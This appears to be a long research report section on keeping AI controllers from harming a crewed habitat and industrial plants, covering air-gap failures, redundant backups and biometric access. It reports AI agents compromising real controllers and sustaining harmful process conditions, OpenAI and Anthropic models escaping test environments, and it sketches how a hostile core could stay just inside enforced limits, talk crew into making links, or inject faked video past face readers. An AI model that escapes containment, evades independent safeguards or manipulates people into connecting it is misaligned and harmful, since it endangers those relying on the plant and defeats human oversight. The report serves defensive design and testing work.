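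Other details make the result less general. The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, so a plant that had changed its passwords would have been a harder target. The attacks on water utilities suggest that many real plants haven't changed theirs, and CISA's advice to those utilities included doing so. The experiment also required the models to pause for a person's approval before anything physical happened. They therefore moved the robotic arm with permission, and the test doesn't show whether a model could have got around a real approval step.

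Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises the firm's industrial security services and cites more than 500 completed assessments. That is no reason to dismiss the test, but the firm also designed the plant, chose the objectives and reported the outcome. A test by someone else on a plant that Booz Allen didn't build would be more convincing.

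The most useful finding for designers may be that two production areas shown as separate on the diagram were joined into one system by a shared gateway, the computer through which operators watched and commanded the plant. The gateway had open, already approved connections to fourteen devices across both areas, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Anyone who controlled it could command all fourteen devices and falsify what the operators saw. A few local protections did better. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a setting on the equipment blocked a remote motor start in one run.

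Booz Allen told its models to attack, so the test measures their ability to do so, not their inclination. It is a fair guide to what could happen if someone took over the habitat's core, or if the core began working around barriers to its goal, but it doesn't show how likely either is. Real attackers have begun to use AI this way. Pogorelec describes an intrusion at several Mexican government organisations, which Dragos reported in May. The attacker used commercial AI to map the networks and pick out a possible route to a water utility's controls, but there was no evidence that the attacker reached them.

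### From access to lasting harm

An attacker who can reach a controller may still be unable to cause damage with it. To test how far AI agents could get, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PLCBench*, connected four commercial controllers to simulated processes, such as a water tank and a heater. They gave each agent network access to one controller and a harmful goal, such as keeping the tank above 85% full, with a limit of one hour and 100 actions. The agent didn't know which protocol the controller used or which of its stored values mattered. The researchers used independent recordings of the network and the process to judge how far each agent got, so an agent couldn't earn credit by claiming success.

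Five models made 240 attempts between them.

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a value in the controller | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process used | 137 |
| Kept the process in a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept it in the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

Sustained harm occurred in 31.3% of the runs. Most of the other runs failed at the start or end of the sequence. In 98 runs, the agent never read any data from the controller. Once an agent could read data, it nearly always managed to change something, so the middle of the sequence offered little protection.

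The early failures depended heavily on the make of controller. Agents read data in 118 of 120 runs on two of the four controllers, but in 24 of 120 on the other two. On those two, an unfamiliar protocol stopped three of the five models in every run, but GPT 5.5, the most successful model, still got through in 16 of its 24 runs. An obscure protocol is therefore a poor substitute for a barrier, because it is likely to fail as models improve, and an operator may not notice when it does.

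Another 62 runs failed at a later stage. They changed a relevant value but didn't keep the process in the harmful condition, often because the normal control loop or a protective function counteracted the change. For example, agents had to hold the heater above 130°C, but a protective trip forced cooling above 135°C. Simply turning up the heat therefore failed, and a successful agent had to keep the temperature between those two limits.

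An AI that has located an independently enforced limit can stay just inside it and still cause harm if harm begins before the limit is reached. For example, if the habitat's guard acts at 2% carbon dioxide, a hostile core could hold the air at 1.9% for weeks. Designers need to set the limit at a level that is harmless over long exposure, not just survivable for a short time.

GPT 5.5 caused sustained harm in 38 of its 48 runs, and in 38 of the 40 in which it changed a relevant value. Newer models have replaced it, so the overall rate of 31.3% probably understates what current models can do. An operator should assume that a capable model with access to a controller can do lasting harm unless a safeguard the model can't alter prevents it.

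When the agents could also see more of the process's internal state, the share of runs that went from changing a relevant value to causing sustained harm rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. That complicates the case for sending plant data to an AI over a one-way link. The data can't harm anything by itself, but if there is also a forgotten connection back to the plant, the data will help the AI use it. The habitat's core probably doesn't need the oxygen controller's internal values to plan the day, so the crew could give it only the gas readings.

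Other limits of the experiment could make it overstate the danger. The controllers were real, but the processes were simplified simulations, and 30 seconds of high temperature would not necessarily destroy a plant. In the habitat, an attacker would have to keep the carbon dioxide removers off for hours while a crew on board could notice. Zhou and colleagues also started every agent with network access, so the results apply only after separation has failed.

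### Test environments that were not closed

AI companies have also failed to keep their models separated from outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment whose network restrictions should have kept them off the internet. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that they compromised four outside services. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Neither company's test environment had an air gap, and neither was an industrial plant. But these cases involve AI directly, and they show that even organisations that expect a model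 to look for weaknesses can be wrong about which networks it can reach.

### Five causes and what hardware can fix

The cases can be grouped by why the separation failed. Some fit more than one group, such as the water utilities whose owners forgot about modems that a contractor had installed.

| Cause | Cases | Would separate hardware have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten or undocumented link | Some modems at US water utilities; probably some of the links that McGurk's teams counted | No, because the link goes around it |
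| Contractor | Davis-Besse; water utilities with networks designed by outside firms | Only if it also kept out the contractor's equipment |
| Removable media | Natanz | No, because a person carries the file |
| Misconfiguration | Anthropic's test environments; apparently the Polish heat and power plant; default passwords in Booz Allen's test | Usually, because a missing cable has no settings |
| Shared service | Synchronised computers at Hatch; the gateway in Booz Allen's test | Yes, if each side has its own |
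| Not established | The British gas-turbine plant; the way into Minnesota's water systems | Unknown |

OpenAI's agents got past restrictions meant to contain them, a case that doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. It is closer to a break-in, like the Triton attack on a plant's safety system, than to a link somebody overlooked.

Separate switches, clocks and power supplies protect well against misconfiguration and shared services. They protect much less against people who bring in a modem, laptop or USB drive, often for good reasons. For example, a contractor who can see a pump's readings from home can fix it sooner. When rules ignore such needs, people tend to create hidden links, so an operator who bans remote access should provide another way to do the same work, such as a data diode that sends readings out to the contractor.

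None of the cases involves an AI causing a carefully maintained air gap to fail, and only Natanz involves an air gap at all. The rest show that many plants never had one, so they don't support critics who cite them as proof that air gaps don't work. This offers supporters of full separation only a little reassurance, because several of these operators also thought they were protected. Separation is easier to check in the habitat, where six people can inspect every cable in five compartments, than at a water utility, whose pumps may be spread over a whole county.

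The size of the site doesn't help against an AI that can get people to make the connection for it. If the core reports a fault in the oxygen generator and recommends plugging in the maintenance laptop, a crew member who follows that advice could create a link that didn't exist when the site was inspected the day before. The crew would need a rule that nobody connects anything to the vital equipment on the core's advice alone.

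### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be audits of plants chosen at random from those whose operators claim they are separated. Auditors would search for cables, radios, modems and shared services, and publish how many they found and how many the operators already knew about. If auditors checked 30 plants and found no undocumented links, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of such plants had one. If they checked 300 and found none, the figure would be about 1%.

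Some of this evidence may already exist unpublished. Companies such as Booz Allen have inspected hundreds of industrial networks, and McGurk's teams inspected hundreds more. Publishing those results without naming the plants would show which causes are common, though plants that pay for an assessment may differ from those that don't.

A single audit shows the state of a plant on one day, and links come back. Suppose that somebody adds an unauthorised link to a plant r times a year on average, at random moments, and that an inspection every T years finds and removes them all. The fraction of time during which at least one link exists is

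1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT).

If a hidden link appears once a year on average, a plant with yearly inspections has one about 37% of the time, compared with about 4% for a plant with monthly inspections.

These fractions matter a great deal for an AI that works inside independently enforced limits. In the earlier example, a safety system that the AI couldn't touch kept accidents to one every 1,000 years. If we assume, pessimistically, that the AI can use any hidden link to disable that system, an accident would happen about every three years with yearly inspections and about every 24 years with monthly ones. If automatic monitoring spotted each new link and staff removed it within an hour, the interval would be about 900 years. The rate of one link a year is invented, and a real figure would have to come from audits. But unless links are extremely rare, the speed at which an operator finds them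 matters more than the quality of the safety valve.

Regular disconnection tests can show that equipment doesn't depend on the core, but they can't rule out a link between the two. If the crew unplug the core for two days, the air can stay good even with a forgotten link to the air equipment still in place. A test that cut only the known connection at Davis-Besse would have left the consultant's line connected. At Hatch, though, a planned disconnection while the reactor was already shut down might well have revealed how the control system reacted to missing data. An operator therefore needs to search for forgotten links as well as run disconnection tests, and should publish how long each disconnection lasted and what stopped working.

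Operators could also use AI to look for the links. They could switch off the pumps and heaters or replace them with simulations, then put a capable model where the AI controller will sit and ask it to reach the vital equipment. If the model succeeded, operators would know of a path to close. Failure would be weaker evidence because the next model might succeed, so they would have to repeat the search whenever they upgraded the controller.

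Outsiders should run such tests, because the people who built a barrier tend to look for the weaknesses they had in mind when they built it. The US government already recommends independent testing in a related field. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes voluntary guidance, led by CISA and the NSA in October 2026, on the environments in which AI companies test their frontier models. An operator applying the same idea to a power station or a water plant would need to know the models' success rate, the number of attempts, which passwords and protections were in place, and whether the plant had an air gap.

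## Whether redundant control networks and backup computers fail together

A crew can safely disconnect an AI core only if something else keeps the air breathable. Engineers usually prepare for failures by installing two or three of everything. That works well against faults that affect one machine at a time, but a single cause can also stop every copy at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The best-documented examples in life support come from ordinary computers on the International Space Station, but they apply fairly directly to AI controllers because a shared wire or program can disable a backup regardless of what is wrong with the main machine.

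### Two networks and several computers

A redundant control backbone is two or more independent networks, any of which can carry the essential commands. In the habitat, every vital controller could have two network ports. One would connect to network A, whose switches and cables run along the floor. The other would connect to network B, which runs along the ceiling, passes through different openings in the walls and has its own power supply. A fire under the floor would then leave network B working.

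The international standard IEC 62439-3 defines the Parallel Redundancy Protocol, which uses both networks at once. The sending device numbers each message and transmits a copy on each network. The receiving device uses whichever copy arrives first and discards the other. If one network fails, copies keep arriving on the other without delay. A network that leaves its spare path idle has to detect the fault and reroute the traffic, which may take too long for a fast control loop.

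The protocol protects only the delivery of messages, so both networks would deliver a wrong command from the core. A core with a port on each network could also overload both, as the Slammer worm overloaded the plant network at Davis-Besse. Both networks therefore belong on the vital side, with a gateway between them and the core.

Designers can install several computers so that the others can outvote a faulty one. If two computers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three, a voting mechanism can follow the majority. The Space Shuttle had four main computers with identical software, which compared their inputs and outputs every three to four milliseconds, according to the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). NASA's contractor United Space Alliance (2007) explains that four computers allowed for two failures, because after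 the first, two of the remaining three could still outvote a second faulty machine.

But if the software was wrong, all four Shuttle computers would make the same error and their outputs would still match. Chevers recalls in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that a review panel considered it an unnecessary risk to fly without a backup. NASA therefore loaded a fifth computer with different software written by another company, according to Johnson's *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study*. The backup could get the Shuttle into orbit or back to Earth but did little else, according to the NASA Office of Logic Design's *Data Processing*. No flight had needed it by 1996, so up to then the Shuttle showed how to build a dissimilar backup but not how well one works in an emergency.

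The backup tracked the vehicle's state partly by monitoring the main computers. A backup for the habitat's core needs its own sensors instead, because if it monitored the core, it could pick up the core's mistakes.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose that each of three channels has a probability p = 0.001 of failing when the crew need it. If failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is p³, or one in a billion. Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from a cause that stops all three. The probability becomes approximately

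βp + [(1 − β)p]³.

With β = 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is less than a billionth. The three channels therefore fail together about 5 times in 100,000, roughly 50,000 times as often as they would if they failed independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure if channels are independent | Chance of failure if 5% of failures are common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
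| Three channels, two must agree | About 1 in 330,000 | About 1 in 19,000 |
| Three channels, any one is enough | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Four channels, any one is enough | 1 in 1 trillion | About 1 in 20,000 |

When channels can fail from a common cause, adding a fourth makes almost no difference, whereas halving β, the fraction of failures that have a common cause, halves the risk. Even so, three channels with β = 5% are about 20 times safer than one, which may be well worth the cost.

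The 5% is only an illustration, the kind of figure engineers use for accidental faults. It doesn't cover failures caused by an AI core that can send commands to all three channels. For those failures, β could be close to 1, and three channels would then be little better than one.

### June 2007: one wire to three computers

The Russian part of the International Space Station had two computer systems, each with three identical units that voted. One system handled command and the other navigation, and either could work with a single unit. On Station (2004), a European Space Agency magazine, reported that the computers had gone 49 months in orbit without a hardware failure. The designers had calculated a mean time between failures of 45,000 hours for each unit, so one of the six should have failed about every ten months. The individual units had an excellent record, but it was not evidence about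 what could stop all of them.

On 13 June 2007, three days after the shuttle Atlantis arrived, all six units lost power. IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007) cites internal NASA reports of a complete shutdown of every channel. The station could no longer fire its Russian thrusters to control its orientation. *More Progress Made to Recover Space Station Computers* (Malik, 2007) reported that an oxygen generator, a carbon dioxide scrubber and other environmental equipment also stopped, and that the temperature in the computers' module rose to just over 80°F.

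Nobody was hurt, because American gyroscopes, with help from thrusters on Atlantis, kept the station pointing the right way, and American equipment made up for some of the lost life support. Lights, fans and communications kept working. One team on the ground began working out how long the station could support three people without the Russian computers. The station's commander, Fyodor Yurchikhin, said afterwards that the mission would have had to stop if the crew had not restored the computers, according to Spaceflight's *Legacy of ISS Computer Crisis* (2008).

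The crew had attached a truss carrying new solar arrays to the station about a minute before the failure, so engineers reasonably suspected the new equipment first. Russian officials blamed a power surge, while NASA's leading theory was electrical noise caused by the station's growth. Both explanations were wrong, but the crew found a repair before anyone knew the cause. On the night of 15 June, they used jumper cables to bypass a protection circuit, and four of the six units restarted, according to ESA's *International Space Station* (2007). All six were running by the next day.

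Over the following weeks, Yurchikhin and his colleague Oleg Kotov took the equipment apart and found wet, corroded pins on a power-monitoring device. The device was meant to switch the computers off during a dangerous surge, and its "power off" line led to all three redundant channels. Corrosion had short-circuited that line, so the computers received a false command to switch off. The jumper cables kept the line inactive. They also left the computers less protected against a real surge, although NASA's station manager said other protection was in place.

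The water probably came from a nearby dehumidifier, which released bursts of moisture as it repeatedly switched on and off. Its cold air also sometimes chilled the cables enough for water to condense on them. When the crew replaced the old computers in August, they found more condensation and mould behind one unit. They made a thermal barrier from a spare reference book and grey tape.

Voting didn't help in this failure, because a voter can ignore a wrong answer from one computer but can't keep three computers running without power. The American equipment helped because it had different computers and did not depend on the Russian line. In the habitat, the crew's emergency switch for the core could cause the same fault if it also cut power to the backup. If the core controls the dehumidifiers, it could also make the air around the backup damp, even with no data link to it.

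### April 2001: three command computers in a day

The American part of the station had already lost all of its command computers once. It had three, all running identical software: one in control, one as an immediate backup and one on standby. Late on 24 April 2001, the first computer could not access its hard drive and went offline. The backup took over automatically but developed similar trouble after eight hours (Burt, 2001, *Computer problems overcome during STS-100*). Controllers switched to the third computer, which also failed to work properly.

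Mission Control lost all data from the station and could talk to the crew only through the docked shuttle, Endeavour. Controllers tested whether the third computer was still receiving commands by telling it to turn off a light in the Destiny laboratory, and the light went out. The crew pointed a camera at the light so that controllers could keep testing commands while the crew slept. Controllers then got the second computer working again, but it failed about 40 minutes later, leaving the station without a working command computer for the first time.

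The designers had planned for the loss of all three command computers. Computers in another module, Unity, ran a program called Mighty Mouse that monitored the three and, if all were out of action, turned their power off and on in turn to make one restart, according to Harwood (2001), in *'Mighty Mouse' computer saves the day aboard station*. The second computer came back, but controllers didn't realise this until the crew woke and checked it with a laptop. The Unity computers failed soon afterwards, but controllers restored them too.

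Engineers at first suspected a software error. *Unlikely failures triggered computer shutdowns* (Harwood, 2001) reported that by 29 April they believed the hard drives in the first and third computers had failed, while the second computer had a known problem that did not permanently damage its drive. The two dead drives had the same design and failed in a similar way at almost the same time, which suggests a common cause but doesn't prove one. *International Space Station Program Status* (Castle, 2001) reported that NASA was preparing that August to send up solid-state memory to replace the drives.

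Mighty Mouse is a good model for a backup because it did one simple job on separate computers. But the habitat's version should start the backup air controls and leave the core off until a person turns it on. If the crew had switched off a core they no longer trusted, restarting it automatically would put them back in danger.

### Programs written separately

The Shuttle's fifth computer was based on the idea that separately written programs have different faults. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers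 ran it on a million more cases and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst gave a wrong result in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, while the paper's statistics imply that independent failures would have produced about 126. Eight programs failed together in two of the cases.

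About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is correct in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot one of the possible orders of the points. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and people tend to make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

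The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. It showed that engineers could not calculate the reliability of a group of programs by multiplying the failure rates of its members, but it didn't show that separate versions were useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Five agent systems, using 23 models, tried to write the program in three languages, and 48 versions passed the acceptance tests. Failures again coincided far more often than independence would predict, in 429 cases instead of about 115. The most common mistake, which appeared across languages and agent systems, was to use the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

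Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. That comparison overstates the benefit for a designer who can screen out bad programs, because one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. The groups that failed did so on about 416 cases on average, close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed isolated mistakes but almost none of the failures in groups where most programs shared the geometric mistake.

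### A second AI as the backup

These results matter for the habitat because an AI may well write the backup's software, even if the backup itself is a simple controller. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested code from twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% when the programs came from the same model. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

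Another option is to make the backup a language model that takes over when the core fails. Running a second copy of the core's model would protect against a broken computer but not against a mistake both copies would make. A different company's model might still share some of the core's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a surprising amount of agreement between companies' models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but more accurate models also tended to make similar mistakes, even across companies.

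The 60% figure measures how often the two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often the second model fails when the first one does. If the crew compared two such models to detect faults, they would get an alarm only when the answers differed, so they would miss about 60% of the cases in which both models were wrong.

Studies of other tasks have also found that language models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while human forecasters typically show correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify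 which one. Including weaker models may explain some of the shortfall, though models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

None of these studies tested AI controllers on physical equipment, and many of the models are old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so joint failures could become rarer even if the remaining mistakes become more alike. The habitat's designers need to know how often a second AI fails in the emergencies where the core fails. Until somebody measures that, a second model is useful as an adviser that may catch some of the core's mistakes, but six people's lives should not depend on it as a backup.

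Backups are needed to guard against manipulation as well as errors. If a misleading message causes the core to shut off the air, a second language model that reads the same message may do the same. A simple controller that reads only a gas sensor can't be manipulated this way because it never receives the message.

### When the safety system is the target

Calculations of common-cause failure don't account for an attacker who tries to disable the backup as well as the main system. Attackers targeted such a backup in June and August 2017, when they used malware called Triton against the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The malware could have kept the safety system from shutting the plant down in an emergency, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The US government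 attributes it to a Russian state research institute.

The attackers reached the safety system through the plant's ordinary networks. Each of the Tricon safety controllers has three internal channels that vote. Voting protects against a broken part, but all three channels run the same program, so it offers little protection against someone who can change that program.

The plant avoided disaster partly by luck. The malware contained bugs, several safety controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant shut down automatically. Investigators then found the malware. The FBI describes the attack as the first designed to allow physical damage and loss of life if a plant entered an unsafe condition. After the August attack, the intruders got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

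Triton shows that a safety system may become a target if it can be reached from the machines it guards against. The attackers were skilled humans, so the case is not evidence that an AI would try to disable a safety system. But an AI controller would start much closer to the safety system than they did, because the operator has already connected the controller to the plant.

The FBI recommends isolated networks for safety systems, with one-way links for any data that other systems need. It says computers used to program the safety controllers should never connect to another network. It also recommends locked cabinets, regular checks on the physical keys that allow reprogramming, and an alarm whenever a controller is in programming mode. The habitat could adopt all of this cheaply. A crew member would have to turn a key on the backup controller before anyone could change its program, and the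 core could not turn that key.

One part of the Triton case doesn't apply to the habitat, whose backup can't make the crew safe by shutting down. If the backup detects a fault in its own program, it should leave the remover running and sound an alarm.

### Nothing in common

The habitat's core and its backup should share no command, power feed, software or maintainer. The simplest way to avoid a shared command is to give each its own machine to control. The core could run one carbon dioxide remover and the backup could run the other, which would have to be large enough for all six people. The backup would start its remover whenever its own sensors showed too much carbon dioxide. This would avoid relying on a switch, which could fail, to transfer control between the computers.

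If the core and the backup charge their batteries from the same converter, a converter failure stops the core and leaves the backup running only until its battery is empty. The backup therefore needs its own solar panels and converter, or enough stored energy to last until the crew can make repairs.

The backup's software should preferably do a different job from the core's. In the radar experiments, the human and AI programmers had to solve the same difficult geometry. The core may have to balance air, power and the movements of six people, but the backup can run its carbon dioxide remover at full capacity until the level falls. This uses more electricity than necessary, but it gives the backup far fewer chances to repeat one of the core's mistakes.

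Maintenance is an easily overlooked way for both systems to fail together. A technician who misunderstands a procedure may make the same error on both in one afternoon. If the crew calibrate every gas sensor with the same mislabelled bottle of test gas, the sensors will all give the same wrong reading. Different crew members should therefore maintain the two systems and use different bottles. With only six people, illness may make that impossible, but they can still leave a few days between jobs so that a mistake on one system can show up before anyone repeats it on the other. The core also shouldn't write the backup's maintenance instructions.

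With dissimilar equipment, the crew need more kinds of spare parts and more training. In 2001, the station's crew replaced a failed command computer with an identical one that had been running experiments, which would have been impossible if every computer were different. The habitat can keep some of this ability to swap parts by making them interchangeable within each system but not between systems. For example, the backup could share spares with the pressure controls, which are also on the vital side, but not with the core.

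The habitat also allows more time to respond to a failure than a spacecraft does during launch. NASA's (2022) training material on common-cause software failures lists responses including dissimilar backup software, manual control, a reduced "safe mode", new software from the ground and a reboot. The last two are more practical when the effects of a failure develop slowly. Carbon dioxide, for example, builds up slowly unless the crew are shut in one compartment.

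### Testing for independence

The crew can test physical independence by disconnecting or switching off each power feed, cable, switch, cooling pump and clock in turn and noting what stops. Both systems should be running during the test, with spare absorbers ready. Anything that stops both systems is a shared cause of failure. The crew should also trace every line that can turn the backup off and find out what else it reaches. On the space station, tracing the "power off" line would have shown, without any statistics, that it led to all three channels.

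Removal tests don't cover faults that make a component work incorrectly rather than stop. The corroded line, for example, caused damage by sending a false command. Testers therefore also need to send false "off" signals, overload each network and give the core wrong readings, while checking that the backup still responds correctly. The crew could run the more dangerous tests on a duplicate system on the ground.

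Mistakes in judgement require a simulator and a large number of emergencies. Suppose that designers run the core and a proposed AI backup through 10,000 simulated emergencies. The core fails in 200 and the backup in 50. If the failures were independent, both would fail in about

200 × 50 / 10,000 = 1

emergency. If they both fail in 20, the backup's overall failure rate of 0.5% is badly misleading, because it fails in 10% of the cases in which the crew need it. Some emergencies are simply harder than others, and Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary and extreme cases separately for this reason. The designers should do the same, but they shouldn't discount the joint failures in difficult cases, since those are the ones in which the core is most likely to need a backup.

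Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems require. To show with 95% confidence that joint failures happen less than once in 20,000 emergencies, designers would need about 60,000 realistic trials without a joint failure. To show a rate below one in a billion, they would need about three billion. Even then, the result would hold only if the simulator reproduced every relevant condition, including wiring faults, damp connectors and technician fatigue.

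A designer who can't prove that two computers are independent can add a backup that isn't a computer, such as the habitat's lithium hydroxide sheets. The sheets can still fail, for instance if they get damp in storage or the crew can't reach them, so every compartment should have some, in sealed packs that the crew inspect by hand.

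## Whether biometric access control admits only the right people

Several of the habitat's safeguards require a person to do something software can't, such as turn the key on the backup controller or accept the core's request at the panel. But the key and the panel's button work for whoever uses them. Biometric access control checks a fingerprint, face or iris, and is meant to establish both that a living person is there and who it is.

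The error rates of these readers apply to AI-run sites with little adjustment, because the readers compare fingerprints the same way whatever runs the plant. The evidence on deliberate attacks applies less well, because most of it concerns human impostors trying to fool a phone or a bank, whereas an AI controller may already be connected to the computer that decides whether a fingerprint matches.

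### From a finger to an open door

The process starts with enrolment, when someone checks a new staff member's identity and a sensor measures their finger or face, usually several times. Software reduces the measurement to a *template*, a compact description that is easier to compare than a picture. For a fingerprint, the template typically records where ridges end or split and which way they run. For a face, it is usually a long list of numbers that a neural network calculates from the image.

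At the door, the sensor takes a new measurement and the software makes a new template from it. The software then calculates a score for how similar the new template is to the stored one. The lock opens if the score is above a threshold.

Two measurements of the same finger never match exactly, because pressure and skin dryness vary from day to day. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) give this variation as the reason for using a threshold. Unlike a password, which is either right or wrong, a fingerprint is only more or less similar to the stored one, so any threshold will sometimes accept the wrong person and sometimes reject the right one. The rates of these two errors are called the *false match rate* and the *false non-match rate*, respectively.

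A mistake at enrolment is worse than a mistake at the door because it is permanent. If somebody enrols an impostor under a technician's name, the scanner will admit the impostor every day with high match scores.

### What the error rates mean in practice

Suppose a power station has enrolled 500 people, who together enter its control room 200 times a day. The table shows how three thresholds might work. The error rates are invented, but they show the usual trade-off.

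| Threshold | False match rate | Chance that an impostor matches at least one of 500 people | False non-match rate | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 1 every five days |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 1% | 2 a day |
| Strict | 1 in 1 million | 0.05% | 8% | 16 a day |

The third column assumes that the impostor simply walks up and presents a finger, and the computer searches the whole list for a match. At the medium threshold, the chance of matching at least one person is

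1 − (1 − 0.0001)^500 ≈ 4.9%.

If the impostor first has to claim to be a particular employee, for example by presenting a badge, the computer makes only one comparison, and the chance of a false match falls to 0.01%. A search of the full employee list is almost 500 times as likely to accept the impostor. In the habitat, where the list has only six people, a full search would wrongly accept a stranger about 0.06% of the time.

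These calculations assume the impostor is a random stranger. In a US Homeland Security test that compared selfies with identity documents, the median system was about 11 times as likely to confuse two demographically similar people as two people picked at random, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. If that ratio applied to the medium threshold, and all 500 employees were demographically similar to the impostor, a full search would produce a false match about 42% of the time, although a single comparison would produce one only about 0.1% of the time.

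Wrongful refusals are a bigger everyday nuisance, since two a day add up to more than 700 a year. A second try helps someone who placed a finger badly, but not someone who has cut it, so the station needs another way in. If that is a guard who lets in one plausible stranger in 50, an impostor can fail the fingerprint check on purpose and have a one-in-50 chance of getting past the guard. The fallback therefore has to be as strong as the reader, and staff have to keep applying it properly after hundreds of uses.

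### Why NIST requires a physical device as well

NIST wrote the guidelines in Special Publication 800-63-4 for computer network logins rather than doors, but their reasoning also applies well to a control room.

NIST's main rule is that a system may use a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a badge or security key that contains a secret. One reason NIST gives is that the false match rate covers impostors who make no effort, so it doesn't measure how often a copied fingerprint would be accepted. Another is that biometrics aren't secret, since people leave fingerprints on whatever they touch and anyone can photograph a face. Under this rule, a thief with a perfect copy of an engineer's fingerprint still needs the engineer's badge, which the station can cancel.

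| Subject | NIST's rule |
|---|---|
| False matches | No more than 1 in 10,000, for all demographic groups |
| False non-matches | Should be below 5% |
| Detecting fakes | Required for faces, recommended for fingerprints and irises |
| Fakes accepted in testing | Should be below 7% |
| Voice recognition | Not allowed |
| Alternative without biometrics | Always required |

Under the same guidelines, a biometric reader must delay each further attempt by at least 30 seconds after five failures in a row, and must stop accepting biometrics after 50 failures. These limits rise to ten and 100 if the reader can detect fakes. An impostor with a stolen badge would need about 45 minutes to use all 100 attempts and would have at most about a 1% chance of a false match.

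The 7% figure deserves more attention than the 1 in 10,000 rate. A reader can meet the recommendation and still accept just under 7% of fakes, which makes it nearly 700 times as likely to accept a fake as a random stranger's fingerprint. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried a fake ten times would be accepted at least once about half the time. A station that relied on the fingerprint alone would therefore be far less secure than its advertised error rate suggests, which is the best argument for also requiring the badge.

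### Fake faces

Comparing templates and detecting fakes are separate tasks. A biometric reader can be excellent at telling two people apart and still accept a photograph of one of them. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies products using its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), which cover both tasks.

The US Department of Homeland Security recently tested 18 commercial systems for detecting fake faces. Six were active systems, which require the user to do something such as turn their head, and twelve were passive systems, which only analyse an image. Three active systems and one passive system caught enough fakes to meet the department's threshold, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Eight of the passive systems were good at letting real users through, so most of these products seem to favour convenience over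 security.

The best results were still respectable. The one successful passive system accepted 1.7% of fakes and refused fewer than 0.5% of real users. One active system accepted no fakes but refused about 6% of real users, which would mean 12 refusals a day at the power station. Results varied similarly in an earlier round of testing, so a buyer learns very little from the claim that a reader "detects fakes". According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, four systems in that round stopped every attack and the median system missed 2% of photographs shown on screens or paper, but one missed 88%.

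Both rounds used smartphones. A reader on a control-room wall can have extra sensors, such as an infrared or depth camera, that make a flat picture easy to reject. Wall readers also cost more to test, and comparable public results for them, or for fake fingerprints, are hard to find. NIST recommends but does not require fake detection for fingerprints, so a fingerprint reader can meet the mandatory rules without it.

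### Video that never passed through the camera

An *injection attack* bypasses the sensor by feeding generated or recorded video into the system behind the camera. This kind of attack matters most for an AI controller, which could carry it out without a body or a physical object. The habitat's core might have months of footage of every crew member from the cameras it uses to track where they are.

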